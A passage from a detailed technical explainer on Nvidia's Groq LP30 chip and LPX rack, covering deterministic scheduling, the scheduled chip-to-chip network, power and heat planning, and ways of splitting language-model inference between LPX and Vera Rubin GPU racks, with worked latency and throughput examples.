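A GPU has no such fixed schedule. Reading data from HBM typically takes hundreds of cycles, and the exact number depends on what else is using the memory. *A Software-defined Tensor Streaming Multiprocessor for Large-scale Machine Learning* (Abts, Kimmell and colleagues, 2022) attributes the unpredictability of CPUs and GPUs to this sharing of memory and network connections during a run.

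GPUs hide the delay by switching to other work. Each core holds many groups of threads, and when one group has to wait for data, a hardware scheduler runs another whose data has arrived. The multipliers stay busy as long as at least one group is ready. This suits prefill, which has thousands of tokens to process in parallel. It also lets a GPU run programs whose execution can't be predicted in advance, which a fixed schedule handles badly.

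The method works less well when decode serves only a few users. Nvidia writes that operations with very small batches are much more sensitive to stalls and to competition for shared hardware. A few hundred wasted cycles hardly matter in a long computation, but they add up in decode because each token passes through dozens of layers, each with several short operations that must run in sequence.

Groq's first chip ran ResNet-50, a model that recognizes objects in images, on one image at a time and took 49 millionths of a second for each. Abts and colleagues compare this with 240 millionths for Goya, an inference chip from Intel's Habana unit. Because the Groq chip's timing is predictable, they knew how many cycles each layer took and could project the speed of two deeper versions of ResNet before putting them on the chip. They calculated 14,300 and 10,700 images per second, but the paper gives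 no measurements to compare with these projections.

Fixed timing also saves hardware. The circuits that dispatch instructions took up less than 3% of the first chip's area. Abts and colleagues claim that their chip did five times as many calculations per transistor as Nvidia's V100, a GPU of the time. Most of that advantage came from the number format, because they compared 8-bit integer arithmetic on the Groq chip with 16-bit arithmetic on the V100. In 16-bit arithmetic, the Groq chip ran at a quarter of its 8-bit rate and did only about 1.2 times as many calculations per transistor as the V100.

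The timetable also makes results repeatable, because it fixes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round floating-point numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A GPU may change the order from run to run, which occasionally changes a model's next token. The Groq chip's matrix module also rounds only once, after adding all 320 products, which StorageReview says gives FP16 inputs the accuracy of FP32. The timetable makes the chip's power use predictable too, and Nvidia uses this to smooth the power demand of the whole rack.

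### Work that resists a timetable

A neural network is mostly a fixed series of calculations, so the LP30 doesn't need a unit for branches, the "if this, do that" steps of ordinary programs. Some of the work in a language model still depends on the data. Attention requires more computation as the KV cache grows, and the experts used in a mixture-of-experts model aren't known until the router picks them.

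The compiler has some ways around this. The first chip has an instruction called gather, which reads from addresses that come from the data instead of the program. In principle, the chip could use it to fetch the weights of whichever expert the router chose, in the same number of cycles each time. For attention, the compiler could reserve enough time for the longest text it expects, or prepare several timetables for different lengths. Either way, running a short text on a timetable for a longer one wastes cycles. Patel and colleagues give this as a reason to leave attention to GPUs, which handle changing workloads well, and to run the FFN on LPUs, since its amount of work per token stays the same.

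Determinism also rules out some shortcuts. Many weights and intermediate results in a neural network are zero or close to it, and some chips save time by skipping them. The time saved depends on the data. Abts and colleagues write that they avoided such techniques to keep the chip's timing and power use strictly predictable.

Memory errors are a related problem, because a retry would disrupt the timetable. The first chip stored nine check bits with every 128 bits of data and used them to correct any single wrong bit immediately. If two bits were wrong, the software had to run the whole inference again, as Abts and colleagues explain in the 2022 paper.

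All of this makes the compiler's work hard. In Groq's first version of ResNet-50, parts of the chip sat idle between layers because one layer could not start reading from memory while another was still writing to it. The engineers rearranged the data across the memory strips and saved about 5,500 cycles, or 6 millionths of a second, on a task that now takes 49 millionths. A cache and a hardware scheduler would have handled some of this automatically, if less efficiently. *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (2026), an article in the chip-industry newsletter More Than Moore, compares programming the first chip to programming a digital signal processor, a chip known for needing close attention from its programmers.

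How much of the grid a model uses also depends on the model's dimensions. Many of ResNet-50's matrices divide into blocks of 256 by 256, which fill only 64% of a 320 by 320 grid. Groq trained a wider version that used the whole grid, and accuracy rose from 75.6% to 77.2% with no loss of speed. A cloud company that serves somebody else's finished model cannot widen it this way. In the DeepSeek matrix of 161 blocks, about 11% of the grid positions would be empty.

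The LP30's memory is also small. One DeepSeek R1 expert takes up 44 megabytes in 8 bits, so the chip has room for at most eleven of a layer's 256 experts. The program also needs some of that space, because chips with this design keep their instructions in the same SRAM. Small memory was less of a problem when Groq started in 2016, a year before a paper introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. XPU.pub notes that BERT, a leading language model of the early 2020s, had 110 million weights and fit easily into a group of eight Groq chips.

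### From the first chip to the LP30

Groq received its first working chips in July 2019 and published *Think Fast* the following year. The 2022 paper used the same chip and extended the timetable to the links between chips, so that one compiler could plan the work of thousands of them. The LP30 inherits both ideas. Comparing the two chips shows how little of the basic design has changed:

| | First chip | LP30 |
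|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 14 nanometers | 4 nanometers |
| Area | 725 mm² | Close to the 858 mm² limit |
| SRAM | 230 MB | 500 MB |
| SRAM bandwidth | 55 or 80 TB/s | 150 TB/s |
| 8-bit calculations per second | 0.75 quadrillion | 1.2 quadrillion |
| 8-bit format for matrices | INT8 | FP8 |
| Unit of work | 320-byte vector | 320-byte vector |
| Links to other chips, both directions | 0.48 TB/s | 2.5 TB/s |

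Groq's own slides from 2022 give both figures for the first chip's SRAM bandwidth. Since that chip, memory capacity has a little more than doubled and arithmetic throughput has grown by about 60%, which are modest gains for a move from 14 to 4 nanometers. The links between chips have become five times as fast, a sensible priority because each chip can hold only a small part of a large model.

Nvidia's product page lists 500 megabytes of memory per LP30 chip and 128 gigabytes per rack, which has 256 chips. These figures match if a gigabyte is 1,000 megabytes. If it is 1,024, the rack total works out to 512 megabytes per chip, a difference too small to affect any conclusion about the machine.

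The evidence supports a 4-nanometer manufacturing process but leaves the exact version less certain than the table suggests. Nvidia has confirmed that Samsung makes the chip, but ServeTheHome takes the process from Groq's earlier statements about its future products. In *Groq Selects Samsung Foundry to Bring Next-gen LPU*, an announcement reproduced by Design & Reuse, Groq said it planned to use SF4X, a 4-nanometer process, and to keep the architecture of its first chip. Patel and colleagues put the LP30 on SF4, a closely related process.

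It is also unclear whether the LP30 is a third generation. Jensen Huang calls it that, but More Than Moore knew of only one earlier Groq chip and suspected that another had failed before reaching the market. According to Patel and colleagues, Groq designed a second chip for Samsung's SF4X process, but its external link circuits could not reach their advertised speed of 112 gigabits per second, and Groq never sold it. The LP30's links do run at that speed. Nvidia took no part in the LP30's design.

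This makes it plausible, but does not prove, that the LP30 is a late, corrected version of the second chip, with the same manufacturer, nearly the same process and the same target speed for its links. Patel and colleagues count the LP30 as a separate generation, and they say its layout closely resembles that of Groq's first chip.

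## How 256 chips run as one machine in an LPX rack

Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic of a single layer among several chips, which read their shares of the weights at the same time. With 16 chips, each reads a sixteenth of the layer's weights in a sixteenth of the time. The chips must then combine their results before the next step can start, which in a typical model happens twice per layer, once after attention and once after the FFN. For a single user, splitting the layer helps only if it saves more time than combining the results takes.

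### What splitting a layer costs

Jon Peddie Research writes the time to send data from one chip to another as a sum of two parts:

transfer time = A + N/B

N is the amount of data and B is the bandwidth of the connection, so N/B is the time the data itself takes to cross. A is the first-bit latency, the delay before any data moves, and it is the same for any amount of data. According to Nvidia, during this delay the system chooses a link, synchronizes the sender and receiver, and resolves conflicts when two chips try to use the same link at once.

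Some invented but realistic numbers show the effect. Suppose a token's vector takes up 10 kilobytes, the connection carries 1 terabyte per second and the first-bit latency is 5 microseconds:

| Tokens processed together | Data sent | First-bit latency | Time for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (decode for one user) | 10 KB | 5 µs | 0.01 µs | 5.01 µs |
| 100 (decode for many users) | 1 MB | 5 µs | 1 µs | 6 µs |
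| 10,000 (prefill) | 100 MB | 5 µs | 100 µs | 105 µs |

Doubling the bandwidth would cut the prefill transfer almost in half. It would make the single user's transfer 0.1% faster.

Now suppose that one chip needs 24 microseconds to read and process a layer, which is about the least a Rubin GPU could take for a layer of Gemma 4 31B. If the time for the data is small enough to ignore, each layer takes 24 microseconds divided by the number of chips, plus two first-bit latencies:

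| First-bit latency | 1 chip | 8 chips | 64 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 µs | 24 µs | 23 µs | 20.4 µs |
| 5 µs | 24 µs | 13 µs | 10.4 µs |
| 0.5 µs | 24 µs | 4 µs | 1.4 µs |

Seven extra chips save one microsecond in the top row, while using 64 chips makes the layer 17 times faster in the bottom row. Real systems are somewhat slower because combining results from 64 chips usually takes several transfers in sequence.

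Fast memory makes the problem harder because it leaves much less time to save by splitting work between chips. An LP30 could read one Gemma layer's worth of data in about 3.4 microseconds. With a first-bit latency of 5 microseconds, the same work split between two LP30s would take 11.7 microseconds, more than three times as long.

At the record speed of 3,431 tokens per second, the chips have 291 microseconds for each token, or 4.9 microseconds to do all the reading, calculating and combining for each of Gemma's 60 layers. Two delays of 5 microseconds per layer would alone exceed that limit, unless a draft model allowed more time by letting each pass through the layers produce several tokens.

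### A network on a timetable

LPX reduces the first-bit latency by having the compiler schedule traffic between chips as well as operations on each chip. Before the program starts, the compiler decides when each 320-byte vector leaves a chip, which link it takes and when it arrives at the next, as Nvidia explains in a May 2026 post about the network.

An LP30 sends a vector over the link in the scheduled cycle, without a request or confirmation, and the receiving chip uses it in the cycle when it arrives. Two vectors never compete for a link because the compiler gives them different times or different routes. On many other systems, according to Nvidia, one chip requests a transfer, another confirms that it has the data and finds it, and the data may then compete with other traffic on the way.

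A correct timetable prevents congestion, so the designers can leave out much of the hardware that handles it. ServeTheHome reports from the Hot Chips talk that the network has no hardware flow control, which lets a receiver signal the sender to pause when the receiver's buffer is full. It also has no virtual channels, which are separate queues that share one wire so that a blocked message doesn't hold up the ones behind it.

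Nvidia says this reduces first-bit latency to "an absolute minimum", but it gives no figure in nanoseconds for either LPX or the systems it compares with LPX. The mechanism is convincing, but the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

Each LP30 also works as a router, because its 96 links cannot connect it directly to all 255 other chips in the rack. Some vectors have to pass through an intermediate chip, which the compiler schedules to forward them. Each extra stop adds a delay that is known at compile time, whereas in an ordinary network data might have to queue at each stop.

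The timetable only works if the chips stay synchronized, but each LP30 runs on its own clock. If two of these clocks differ by 100 parts per million, then at 1.5 gigahertz the faster one gains a full cycle on the other every 6.7 microseconds. That adds up to more than 40 cycles in the time LPX takes to generate one token at the record speed. An error of a single cycle can make a chip add the wrong numbers.

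LPX coordinates its chips with a plesiosynchronous, or "nearly synchronous", protocol. The link hardware cancels the drift between neighboring clocks, and software resynchronizes the chips from time to time. Nvidia says this means the system doesn't have to hold data back in case another chip is running late, a practice called defensive buffering.

The company also claims that the method can make thousands of LPUs behave like one core, with links that are more like the wires inside a chip than a network. That would take several racks, since each has 256 LPUs, and the May post includes no measurements at that scale.

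At least one published result shows how steady response times are on LPX. In a post on agent security, Nvidia (2026) reports tests of decision models, which return a single verdict, such as whether an agent's next command is safe, instead of a text. The 95th-percentile response time on LPX was within 2% of the median, so nearly all requests took about the same time. When Gemma 4 31B made the decisions, the median was 11 times lower than on the comparison hardware and the 95th percentile was 26 times lower, which implies that the 95th percentile on the comparison hardware was about 2.4 times its median. Nvidia ran the comparison to promote its own product, and waiting requests may explain part of the spread on the other hardware. Still, a 2% gap is what one would expect from a machine that runs on a fixed schedule.

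Jon Peddie Research points out that scheduling transfers in advance sacrifices some flexibility, as it does on the chip itself. If the compiler reserves time on a link for data that a program turns out not to need, that time can't be reassigned to another transfer at short notice.

### One matrix product on 16 chips

The compiler plans calculations in the same 320-byte units as transfers, so a chip can send part of a result while it works on the rest. To illustrate the benefit, suppose 16 LP30s, all directly linked to one another, split a matrix with 5,120 rows and 20,480 columns, stored at 8 bits per weight.

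Each chip gets 1,280 columns, which make four groups of 320. A group consists of 16 blocks of 320 by 320 weights. Suppose that the LP30 has four multiplier grids and fills each in 20 cycles, as Groq's first chip did. One group then takes 80 cycles. Leaving aside the few cycles that data spends moving around inside a chip, the schedule looks like this:

1. At cycle 0, every chip has a full copy of the token's vector and its own share of the weights in SRAM. All 16 start on their first group of columns.
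2. At cycle 80, each chip has 320 finished results. It converts them to 8 bits, which makes exactly one 320-byte vector, and starts sending copies to the other 15 chips.
3. A link runs at 112 gigabits per second, or 14 gigabytes per second, so sending the vector takes 23 nanoseconds. That is about 34 cycles. Meanwhile the multipliers are already busy with the second group, which they finish at cycle 160.
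4. The third and fourth groups follow at cycles 240 and 320. Each time, the links have been free for a while before the next vector is ready.
5. At about cycle 354, plus the first-bit latency, the last vectors arrive. Every chip now has all 20,480 results at addresses that the compiler chose beforehand, and the next matrix product can begin.

Sending each piece as soon as it is ready overlaps three of the four transfers with the arithmetic. This takes about a fifth less time than having each chip finish all four groups before sending anything, in which case the last vector would arrive at cycle 456.

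A single LP30 would need 5,120 cycles for the whole matrix at the same pace. The 16 chips would be about 14 times faster if the first-bit latency were zero, and about nine times faster if it were 200 cycles, or 0.13 microseconds. With the 5 microseconds from the earlier example, or 7,500 cycles, they would be slower than the single chip.

The chips can also divide the work of attention. Nvidia says LPX splits the KV cache as well as the weights across chips, so each chip reads only part of a long conversation. It credits the combined techniques with "order-of-magnitude speedups" in the heaviest attention operations, but again gives no measurement of that step alone.

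### The rack's figures

Nvidia's figures for the rack should equal 256 times its figures for the chip, and they nearly do:

| | One chip | 256 chips | Nvidia's figure for the rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM capacity | 0.5 GB | 128 GB | 128 GB |
| SRAM bandwidth | 150 TB/s | 38.4 PB/s | 40 PB/s |
| 8-bit calculations | 1.2 petaflops | 307 petaflops | 315 petaflops |
| Chip-to-chip bandwidth | 2.5 TB/s | 640 TB/s | 640 TB/s |

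The rack's SRAM bandwidth of 40 petabytes per second is rounded up from 38.4, which overstates it by 4%. For arithmetic speed, the chip's figure is rounded instead of the rack's. Nvidia (2026) gives the LP30's clock speed as 1.5 gigahertz in a December post on quantum computing. At that speed, 256 chips with the first Groq chip's 409,600 multipliers each would reach 315 petaflops, which matches the rack's figure, so the number of multipliers per chip has very probably not changed since 2019.

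At 112 gigabits per second each, 96 links carry 1.34 terabytes per second in each direction, or 2.7 terabytes per second in both directions combined. Nvidia gives the bandwidth as roughly 2.5 terabytes per second. Error-correcting bits may account for the 7% difference. They are especially useful on a network where a damaged vector, if sent again, would arrive too late for its scheduled slot.

The total of 640 terabytes per second counts traffic in both directions at every chip, so a byte that goes from one LP30 to another is counted twice, once as it leaves and once as it arrives. Together, the chips can send at most about 320 terabytes per second. An LP30 can read its own memory about 120 times as fast as it can send data to other chips, so it makes sense to leave the weights where they are and move only the much smaller vectors.

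### Trays, memory and cooling

The LPUs sit in metal trays that slide into the rack, and published descriptions differ on the number of trays. In March, Nvidia described 32 trays, each 1U high and holding eight LPUs (a U is 1.75 inches, the standard unit of rack height). In August, StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* described a 2U tray with sixteen LPUs, but its picture caption still described a 1U tray with eight.

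According to Nvidia's December post, the rack has 16 trays, each 2U high with 16 LPUs, and the 32-tray layout is out of date. Both versions have 256 chips and take up 32U, so Nvidia in effect merged the trays in pairs. The larger tray brings more chips close together, and all 16 have direct links to one another, as the matrix example assumes.

Nvidia's March table lists 4 gigabytes of SRAM, 9.6 petaflops and 20 terabytes per second of chip-to-chip bandwidth per tray. The current tray has twice as much of each.

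According to the December post, half of the tray's LPUs are on top of the circuit board and half are underneath. The tray also contains:

- a host CPU
- a BlueField-4, a processor that handles network traffic, for which StorageReview lists a ConnectX-9 network card as an alternative
- two Ethernet ports of 400 gigabits per second each
- two FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, with their own DRAM
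- 64 optical chip-to-chip links

StorageReview counts 32 optical links, a figure that may come from the earlier design. The old tray would have had 32 if each LPU has always had four.

Connectors at the back of each tray plug into a copper backplane, which links all 256 LPUs without loose cables inside the trays. Links can also run from rack to rack, presumably through the optical connections. The 32 Ethernet ports are far too slow for tensor parallelism. Together they carry 1.6 terabytes per second in each direction, about a two-hundredth of the chip-to-chip network's bandwidth.

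DRAM gives the rack a second, much larger memory. In March, Nvidia listed up to 256 gigabytes per tray attached to what it called fabric expansion logic, apparently the FPGAs, and up to 128 gigabytes attached to the host CPU. The total for 32 trays is up to 12.3 terabytes. If that total hasn't changed, each of the 16 larger trays has up to 768 gigabytes.

The rack has almost 100 times as much DRAM as SRAM, but the time to read from DRAM varies slightly, so the compiler cannot assign each read an exact cycle. Weights that the model needs for every token therefore have to stay in SRAM to arrive on schedule. ServeTheHome reports that the LPUs use an FPGA bridge to reach anything outside the compiler's schedule, such as an external KV cache or a GPU rack.

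The liquid-cooled trays sit in Nvidia's standard MGX rack, which it also uses for other systems. ServeTheHome says Nvidia chose this rack for mass production and reliability, since Nvidia and its suppliers have already tested the design. The shared design also makes LPX easier to install in a data center prepared for Vera Rubin.

### Planning power and heat

The current a processor draws can jump within a few nanoseconds, for example when its multipliers start work after a pause. The regulators that supply the current take longer to respond, and in the meantime the voltage dips, which engineers call droop. If the voltage falls too far, the circuits slow down and may produce wrong results. When the work stops suddenly, the voltage overshoots.

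An LPU's work is scheduled in advance, while the exact timing of a GPU's next burst of work can't be predicted. According to ServeTheHome, Nvidia's engineers said at Hot Chips that LPX uses the schedule to request current from the regulators before the chips need it. They said this reduces voltage droop by 60% and also reduces overshoot. The baseline is presumably the same hardware without this feature.

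Less droop can save energy because designers normally set the voltage high enough to survive the worst dip. For example, if a chip needs at least 0.70 volts and droop can reach 0.05 volts, its supply must stay at 0.75 volts. If droop shrinks by 60%, to 0.02 volts, a supply of 0.72 volts is enough. The power a chip uses to switch its circuits rises with the square of the voltage, so this change would cut that power by about 8%. The report on the talk does not say whether Nvidia lowers the voltage or keeps the extra margin for reliability, so the 60% figure alone is little guide to the rack's electricity use.

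Smoothing power demand also matters for the whole rack. Since its 256 chips follow one timetable, many of them may start heavy work at the same instant, and their jumps in demand then add up. A compiler can predict these jumps and spread them out. A data center operator could also plan for the peak a program will reach, instead of reserving power for the worst case. Nvidia evidently considers this a selling point, since *Groq 3 LPX*, an index of its technical posts, lists one from September 15, 2026 on how deterministic execution makes fast inference more power-efficient. The post starts from the premise that power is "a defining constraint" for AI data centers.

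The software can also plan for heat, because the compiler can work out in advance which parts of a chip will work hardest. ServeTheHome reports that the software spreads work across the chip to avoid hot spots. Most processors throttle when they get too hot, lowering their clock speed until they cool down. Throttling makes a GPU somewhat slower, but an LP30 that slowed down on its own would miss its scheduled transfers. The chips waiting for its data would still read on schedule and get the wrong values, so LPX has to prevent overheating before it happens.

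## How LPX racks and Vera Rubin NVL72 racks share the work

An LPX rack has 128 gigabytes of fast memory, less than half of what a single Rubin GPU carries. That is enough for a small model and a few conversations, but not for the trillion-weight models that Nvidia mostly has in mind. So Nvidia pairs LPX with Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, and in its August technical post Nvidia describes three ways to divide a model between them:

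| Arrangement | Rubin GPUs | LPX | What crosses between racks | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill-decode disaggregation | Prefill | All of decode | The KV cache | Once per turn |
| Attention-FFN disaggregation (AFD) | Prefill, and attention during decode | FFNs during decode | A token's vector, out and back | Once per full-attention layer, for every token |
| Speculative decoding with an external drafter | The large model | A small draft model | Draft tokens and the result of the check | Once per group of draft tokens |

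How often data passes between racks, shown in the last column, largely determines how hard each arrangement is to build. A ten-microsecond delay between racks is negligible if it occurs once per turn, but at 120 times per token it limits the user to about 800 tokens per second, even before counting the time the chips spend on calculations.

### Prefill on the GPUs, decode on LPX

In prefill-decode disaggregation, the GPUs process the input, build the KV cache and send it to LPX. The LPUs hold all of the model's weights in SRAM and generate the whole answer without using the GPUs again. The GPUs and LPUs therefore each need their own copy of the model.

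For Gemma 4 31B, the cache for 100,000 tokens takes up 4.5 gigabytes at 8 bits per number. Receiving it would take 90 milliseconds through a single 400-gigabit Ethernet port on the LPX rack, or about 3 milliseconds through all 32 ports. At the record speed, a 600-token answer takes 175 milliseconds, so the transfer would add a noticeable delay through one port but not through all 32.

The GPUs can send less data on later turns. If the agent opens a 2,000-token file and LPX has kept the cache from the previous turn, the GPUs have to send only about half a gigabyte. Most of that is for the sliding-window layers, whose contents the new file has completely replaced. But to process the file, the GPUs need the keys and values of the answer that LPX has just written. LPX could send them back, or the GPUs could recompute them by running prefill on the answer together with the file. Nvidia's post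 describes only the transfer from the GPUs to LPX.

This arrangement suits models that are small for their quality and have compact caches. Gemma's weights fill 31 of the rack's 128 gigabytes. The remaining 97 can hold 21 conversations of 100,000 tokens, or somewhat fewer once the compiler reserves space for instructions and intermediate results. Llama 3 70B has a little over twice as many weights but no sliding windows, and its cache for a conversation of that length takes 33 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. With 8-bit weights, an LPX rack could hold the model and one such conversation, while an NVL72 rack could hold the model and more than 600.

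LPX can fall back on its slower DRAM. Patel and colleagues write that the FPGAs on each tray add up to 256 gigabytes each, which can store KV caches when LPX does all of the decoding, but that each LPU has only one 100-gigabit link to an FPGA. Across 256 LPUs that makes 3.2 terabytes per second, less than a ten-thousandth of the SRAM bandwidth. Reading Gemma's 4.5 gigabytes through those links for every token would take 1.4 milliseconds and cap the speed at about 700 tokens per second, roughly what one Rubin GPU could manage. DRAM is therefore fine for storing the cache of a conversation that is waiting for its next turn, but reading the cache from there during an answer would lose most of the speed the buyer paid for.

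The arrangement also does nothing for the time before the first token appears, which depends on the GPUs.

### Attention on the GPUs, feed-forward layers on LPX

Attention-FFN disaggregation splits decode itself. The KV cache stays in the GPUs' large memory, and the FFN weights go into the LPUs' SRAM. In a mixture-of-experts model, one token passes through a layer like this:

1. The GPUs compute attention for the token, using the KV cache.
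2. The router picks the experts for this token.
3. The GPUs send the token's vector to the LPUs that hold those experts, a step called dispatch.
4. The LPUs multiply the vector by the experts' weights.
5. The results return to the GPUs, which merge them into one vector (combine) and start on the next layer.

This split gives each type of rack the kind of data it can store. When a conversation grows from 10,000 to 400,000 tokens, a model without sliding-window attention needs 40 times as much cache, but its FFN weights stay the same size. StorageReview points out that the number of LPX racks therefore depends on the model, not on the length of users' conversations. This removes an old weakness of SRAM-only chips.

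StorageReview counts 11.3 billion weights in the experts of one DeepSeek R1 layer, so one LPX rack can hold the experts of eleven such layers at 8 bits per weight. If engineers keep each layer's experts in one rack, the GPUs can send a vector directly to the rack that holds the next FFN, and the LPX racks need to exchange very little data with each other.

The vectors are small. One with 7,168 entries at 8 bits each is 7 kilobytes, and a 400-gigabit port can send it in 0.14 microseconds. Even eight copies for eight experts take about a microsecond. So for one user, the problem is how often the vector has to travel between the racks, not the bandwidth between them.

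### Eight microseconds per crossing

For example, a model with 60 layers, all with full attention, would have one millisecond per token and 16.7 microseconds per layer if it had to generate 1,000 tokens per second for one user without speculative decoding. The vector crosses between the racks twice per layer, or 120 times per token, which leaves 8.3 microseconds for each crossing and the calculation before it.

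| One-way delay between racks | Spent on crossings per token | Left per layer for attention and FFN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 µs | 120 µs | 14.7 µs |
| 3 µs | 360 µs | 10.7 µs |
| 5 µs | 600 µs | 6.7 µs |
| 8 µs | 960 µs | 0.7 µs |

Nvidia's two technical posts on LPX do not give the delay between an NVL72 rack and an LPX rack. The delay must be longer than a scheduled hop between neighboring LPUs, because data passes through the GPU's network hardware, at least one Ethernet switch and the FPGA on the LPX tray.

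Attention takes up much of the remaining time. With Llama 3 70B's attention layout, one layer's cache for 100,000 tokens takes up 410 megabytes. A single Rubin GPU needs at least 18.6 microseconds to read that much, which exceeds the time budget even before counting the time to move the vector. Eight GPUs sharing the read would need 2.3 microseconds, plus the time to combine their results. The GPUs would then face the same coordination problem that LPX was built to avoid, though only for half of each layer.

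Sliding windows also reduce the number of crossings. Nvidia says vectors cross once per *full-attention* layer, which implies that LPX runs the other layers by itself. This makes sense because a windowed layer's cache is small and stops growing. In a 60-layer model arranged like Gemma, only ten layers have full attention, so the vector crosses 20 times per token instead of 120, which leaves 50 microseconds for each crossing. Researchers have proposed the same division. A September 2026 paper by Tschand and colleagues, cited in *FastAFD* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), puts the full-attention layers on one kind of machine and everything else on another.

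AFD therefore works best for a very large mixture-of-experts model that is used for long conversations and has few full-attention layers. A deep model with full attention in every layer is the worst case for speed. A dense model small enough for one LPX rack gains little from the split unless its caches are too big for SRAM.

### What others have measured with the same split

Systems before Nvidia's used AFD for a different purpose. *MegaScale-Infer* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from ByteDance and Peking University that splits attention and experts between two groups of GPUs to avoid wasting computing capacity. An A100 GPU needs about 156 tokens per block of 16-bit weights to keep its multipliers busy. In a model that sends each token to two of eight experts, a batch of 156 tokens gives each expert only 39, so three quarters of the capacity sits idle. If several groups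 of attention GPUs send their tokens to one shared set of experts, each expert gets a full batch.

With its largest model, which had 317 billion weights, MegaScale-Infer produced up to 1.9 times as many tokens per GPU as Nvidia's serving software, TensorRT-LLM. The latency limit was 150 milliseconds per token, equivalent to just under seven tokens per second for each user.

ByteDance also tried using two types of GPU. It ran attention on the H20, which has a lot of fast memory for its price, and the experts on the L40S, which has a lot of computing power for its price. Nvidia's pairing follows the same logic for attention but the opposite logic for the experts. ByteDance gathered enough tokens to make computing power the limit, whereas LPX serves so few users at a time that the experts need fast memory. Although both systems divide the model the same way, a good result for one is weak evidence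 about the other.

StepFun (2025), in *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable*, set a stricter target of 50 milliseconds per token. It designed a 61-layer model around the split and allotted 16.6 milliseconds each to attention, FFN and communication. On Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, the model reached 4,039 tokens per second per GPU with a 4,000-token context, compared with 2,324 for DeepSeek-V3. The model also uses a new attention design, so the gain cannot be attributed entirely to AFD.

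StepFun's time budget is 820 microseconds per layer, including about 270 for communication. The illustrative LPX model has 16.7 microseconds per layer in total, about a fiftieth as much, so Step-3 doesn't prove that the split works at 1,000 tokens per second.

Fu and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, ran the comparison most relevant to Nvidia's racks. They built an AFD system for the GB200 NVL72, an earlier Nvidia rack with 72 GPUs, and compared it on the same rack with the usual method, in which every GPU does attention and also holds a share of the experts. They tuned both systems and tested three mixture-of-experts models with contexts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. AFD's total output was 0.99 to 1.17 times that of the usual method. It was 1.3 to 2.4 times that of a weaker baseline that spread the experts over just four GPUs, which suggests that some of the larger gains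 in earlier papers came from the choice of baseline.

The paper breaks the speedup into three factors:

speedup = batch gain × overlap gain × r/(r + 1)

The batch gain comes from the memory that attention GPUs save by not storing experts. The overlap gain comes from running experts and attention at the same time. The last factor, r/(r + 1), accounts for the GPUs that serve no users, since every r attention groups, which hold the conversations, need one group that holds only experts. For Qwen3 with 16,000 tokens, the two gains multiplied to 1.28 and there were eleven attention groups for each expert group, so the overall gain was 1.28 × 11/12, or 1.17.

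Moving the experts off a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack can increase the batch size only modestly, because it frees very little memory. The rack has 20.7 terabytes of GPU memory, and DeepSeek R1 at 8 bits takes up about 3% of it.

LPX changes the last factor, since the experts no longer occupy any GPUs. Fu and colleagues estimate that with experts on LPX-style chips the speedup could reach 1.76, or 2.48 with speculative decoding. These figures are upper bounds from a model, not measurements from an LPX rack. They assume that the FFN takes no time, and they count output per GPU, which leaves out the cost of the LPX racks that an operator would have to pay.

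Other studies agree that the benefit is conditional. *AFD-Ledger* (Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used an analytical model to compare the best AFD and ordinary setups for the same budget. With one type of hardware, AFD won in only a minority of cases (7 of 36, by Fu and colleagues' count). With mixed hardware, it found that picking a plausible chip for each role is not enough, because the devices have to complement each other across the whole installation. *Revealing the Challenges of Attention-FFN Disaggregation for Modern MoE Models* (2026) describes AFD as promising mainly where the network is very fast and the model has a few large experts instead of many small ones. In simulations of agent workloads, *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) found that giving each stage its own hardware produced up to 2.06 times the throughput of traditional serving, but only when prefill made up much of the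 work. Splitting attention from FFN beat a plain prefill-decode split only when the two parts could run on substantially different devices.

A Rubin GPU and an LP30 do differ substantially. But all of these studies mainly measure how many tokens a budget buys, while Nvidia's main argument for LPX is how fast one user gets them. The research gives good reason to doubt that AFD makes serving cheaper in general. It provides little evidence on whether AFD can deliver a very fast stream from a very large model, because none of the studies tried to do that. A full decoding step in FastAFD takes around 30 milliseconds, or about 33 tokens per second for each user without speculative decoding.

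### Drafting on LPX, checking on the GPUs

Speculative decoding avoids most of the crossings. A small draft model on LPX generates the next few tokens, for example four. The large model on the GPUs then processes all four in a single pass, much as in prefill, and computes what it would have generated at each position. It accepts the draft up to the first token that fails the check, replaces that token with its own and discards the rest. If all four pass, it adds a fifth. Users get the same quality as from the large model alone, because the large model checks or generates every token they receive.

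The gain depends on how often drafts pass. Let a be the chance that the large model accepts a draft token, given that it has accepted the ones before it, and let k be the number of tokens in the draft. The check always yields one token from the large model. It yields one more with probability a, another with probability a², and so on up to aᵏ. The expected number of tokens per check is therefore

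1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and k = 4, the formula gives about 3.4. It assumes that every token is equally easy to predict, which isn't true of real text. In a program, for example, a closing bracket is much easier to predict than the name of a new variable.

To see what LPX contributes, suppose that the large model needs 5 milliseconds for a check, however many draft tokens there are, and ignore the network. On its own it would produce 200 tokens per second. Suppose also that a draft model takes 1 millisecond per token on a GPU and 0.2 on LPX:

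| Acceptance rate | Draft length | Tokens per check | Speed with drafts from a GPU | Speed with drafts from LPX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.9 | 215/s | 334/s |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3.4 | 374/s | 580/s |
| 0.8 | 8 | 4.3 | 333/s | 656/s |

Doubling the draft length still saves time with the fast drafter, but with the slow one the extra tokens take more time than they save. Drafting could also continue while the GPUs are checking, as Nvidia suggests when it describes the draft model running ahead of the verifier. In the best case, drafting would then add no time, although a rejected token makes everything drafted after it useless.

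In the example with four draft tokens, output would reach only 672 tokens per second even if drafting took no time. The GPUs must still read the large model's weights and cache from HBM for every check, which limits how much LPX can speed up this arrangement.

An acceptance rate of 0.8 may also be too high. Patel and colleagues put the usual gain at 1.5 to 2 tokens per step. Fu and colleagues set their tests to about 1.8 accepted tokens per step, with three-token drafts.

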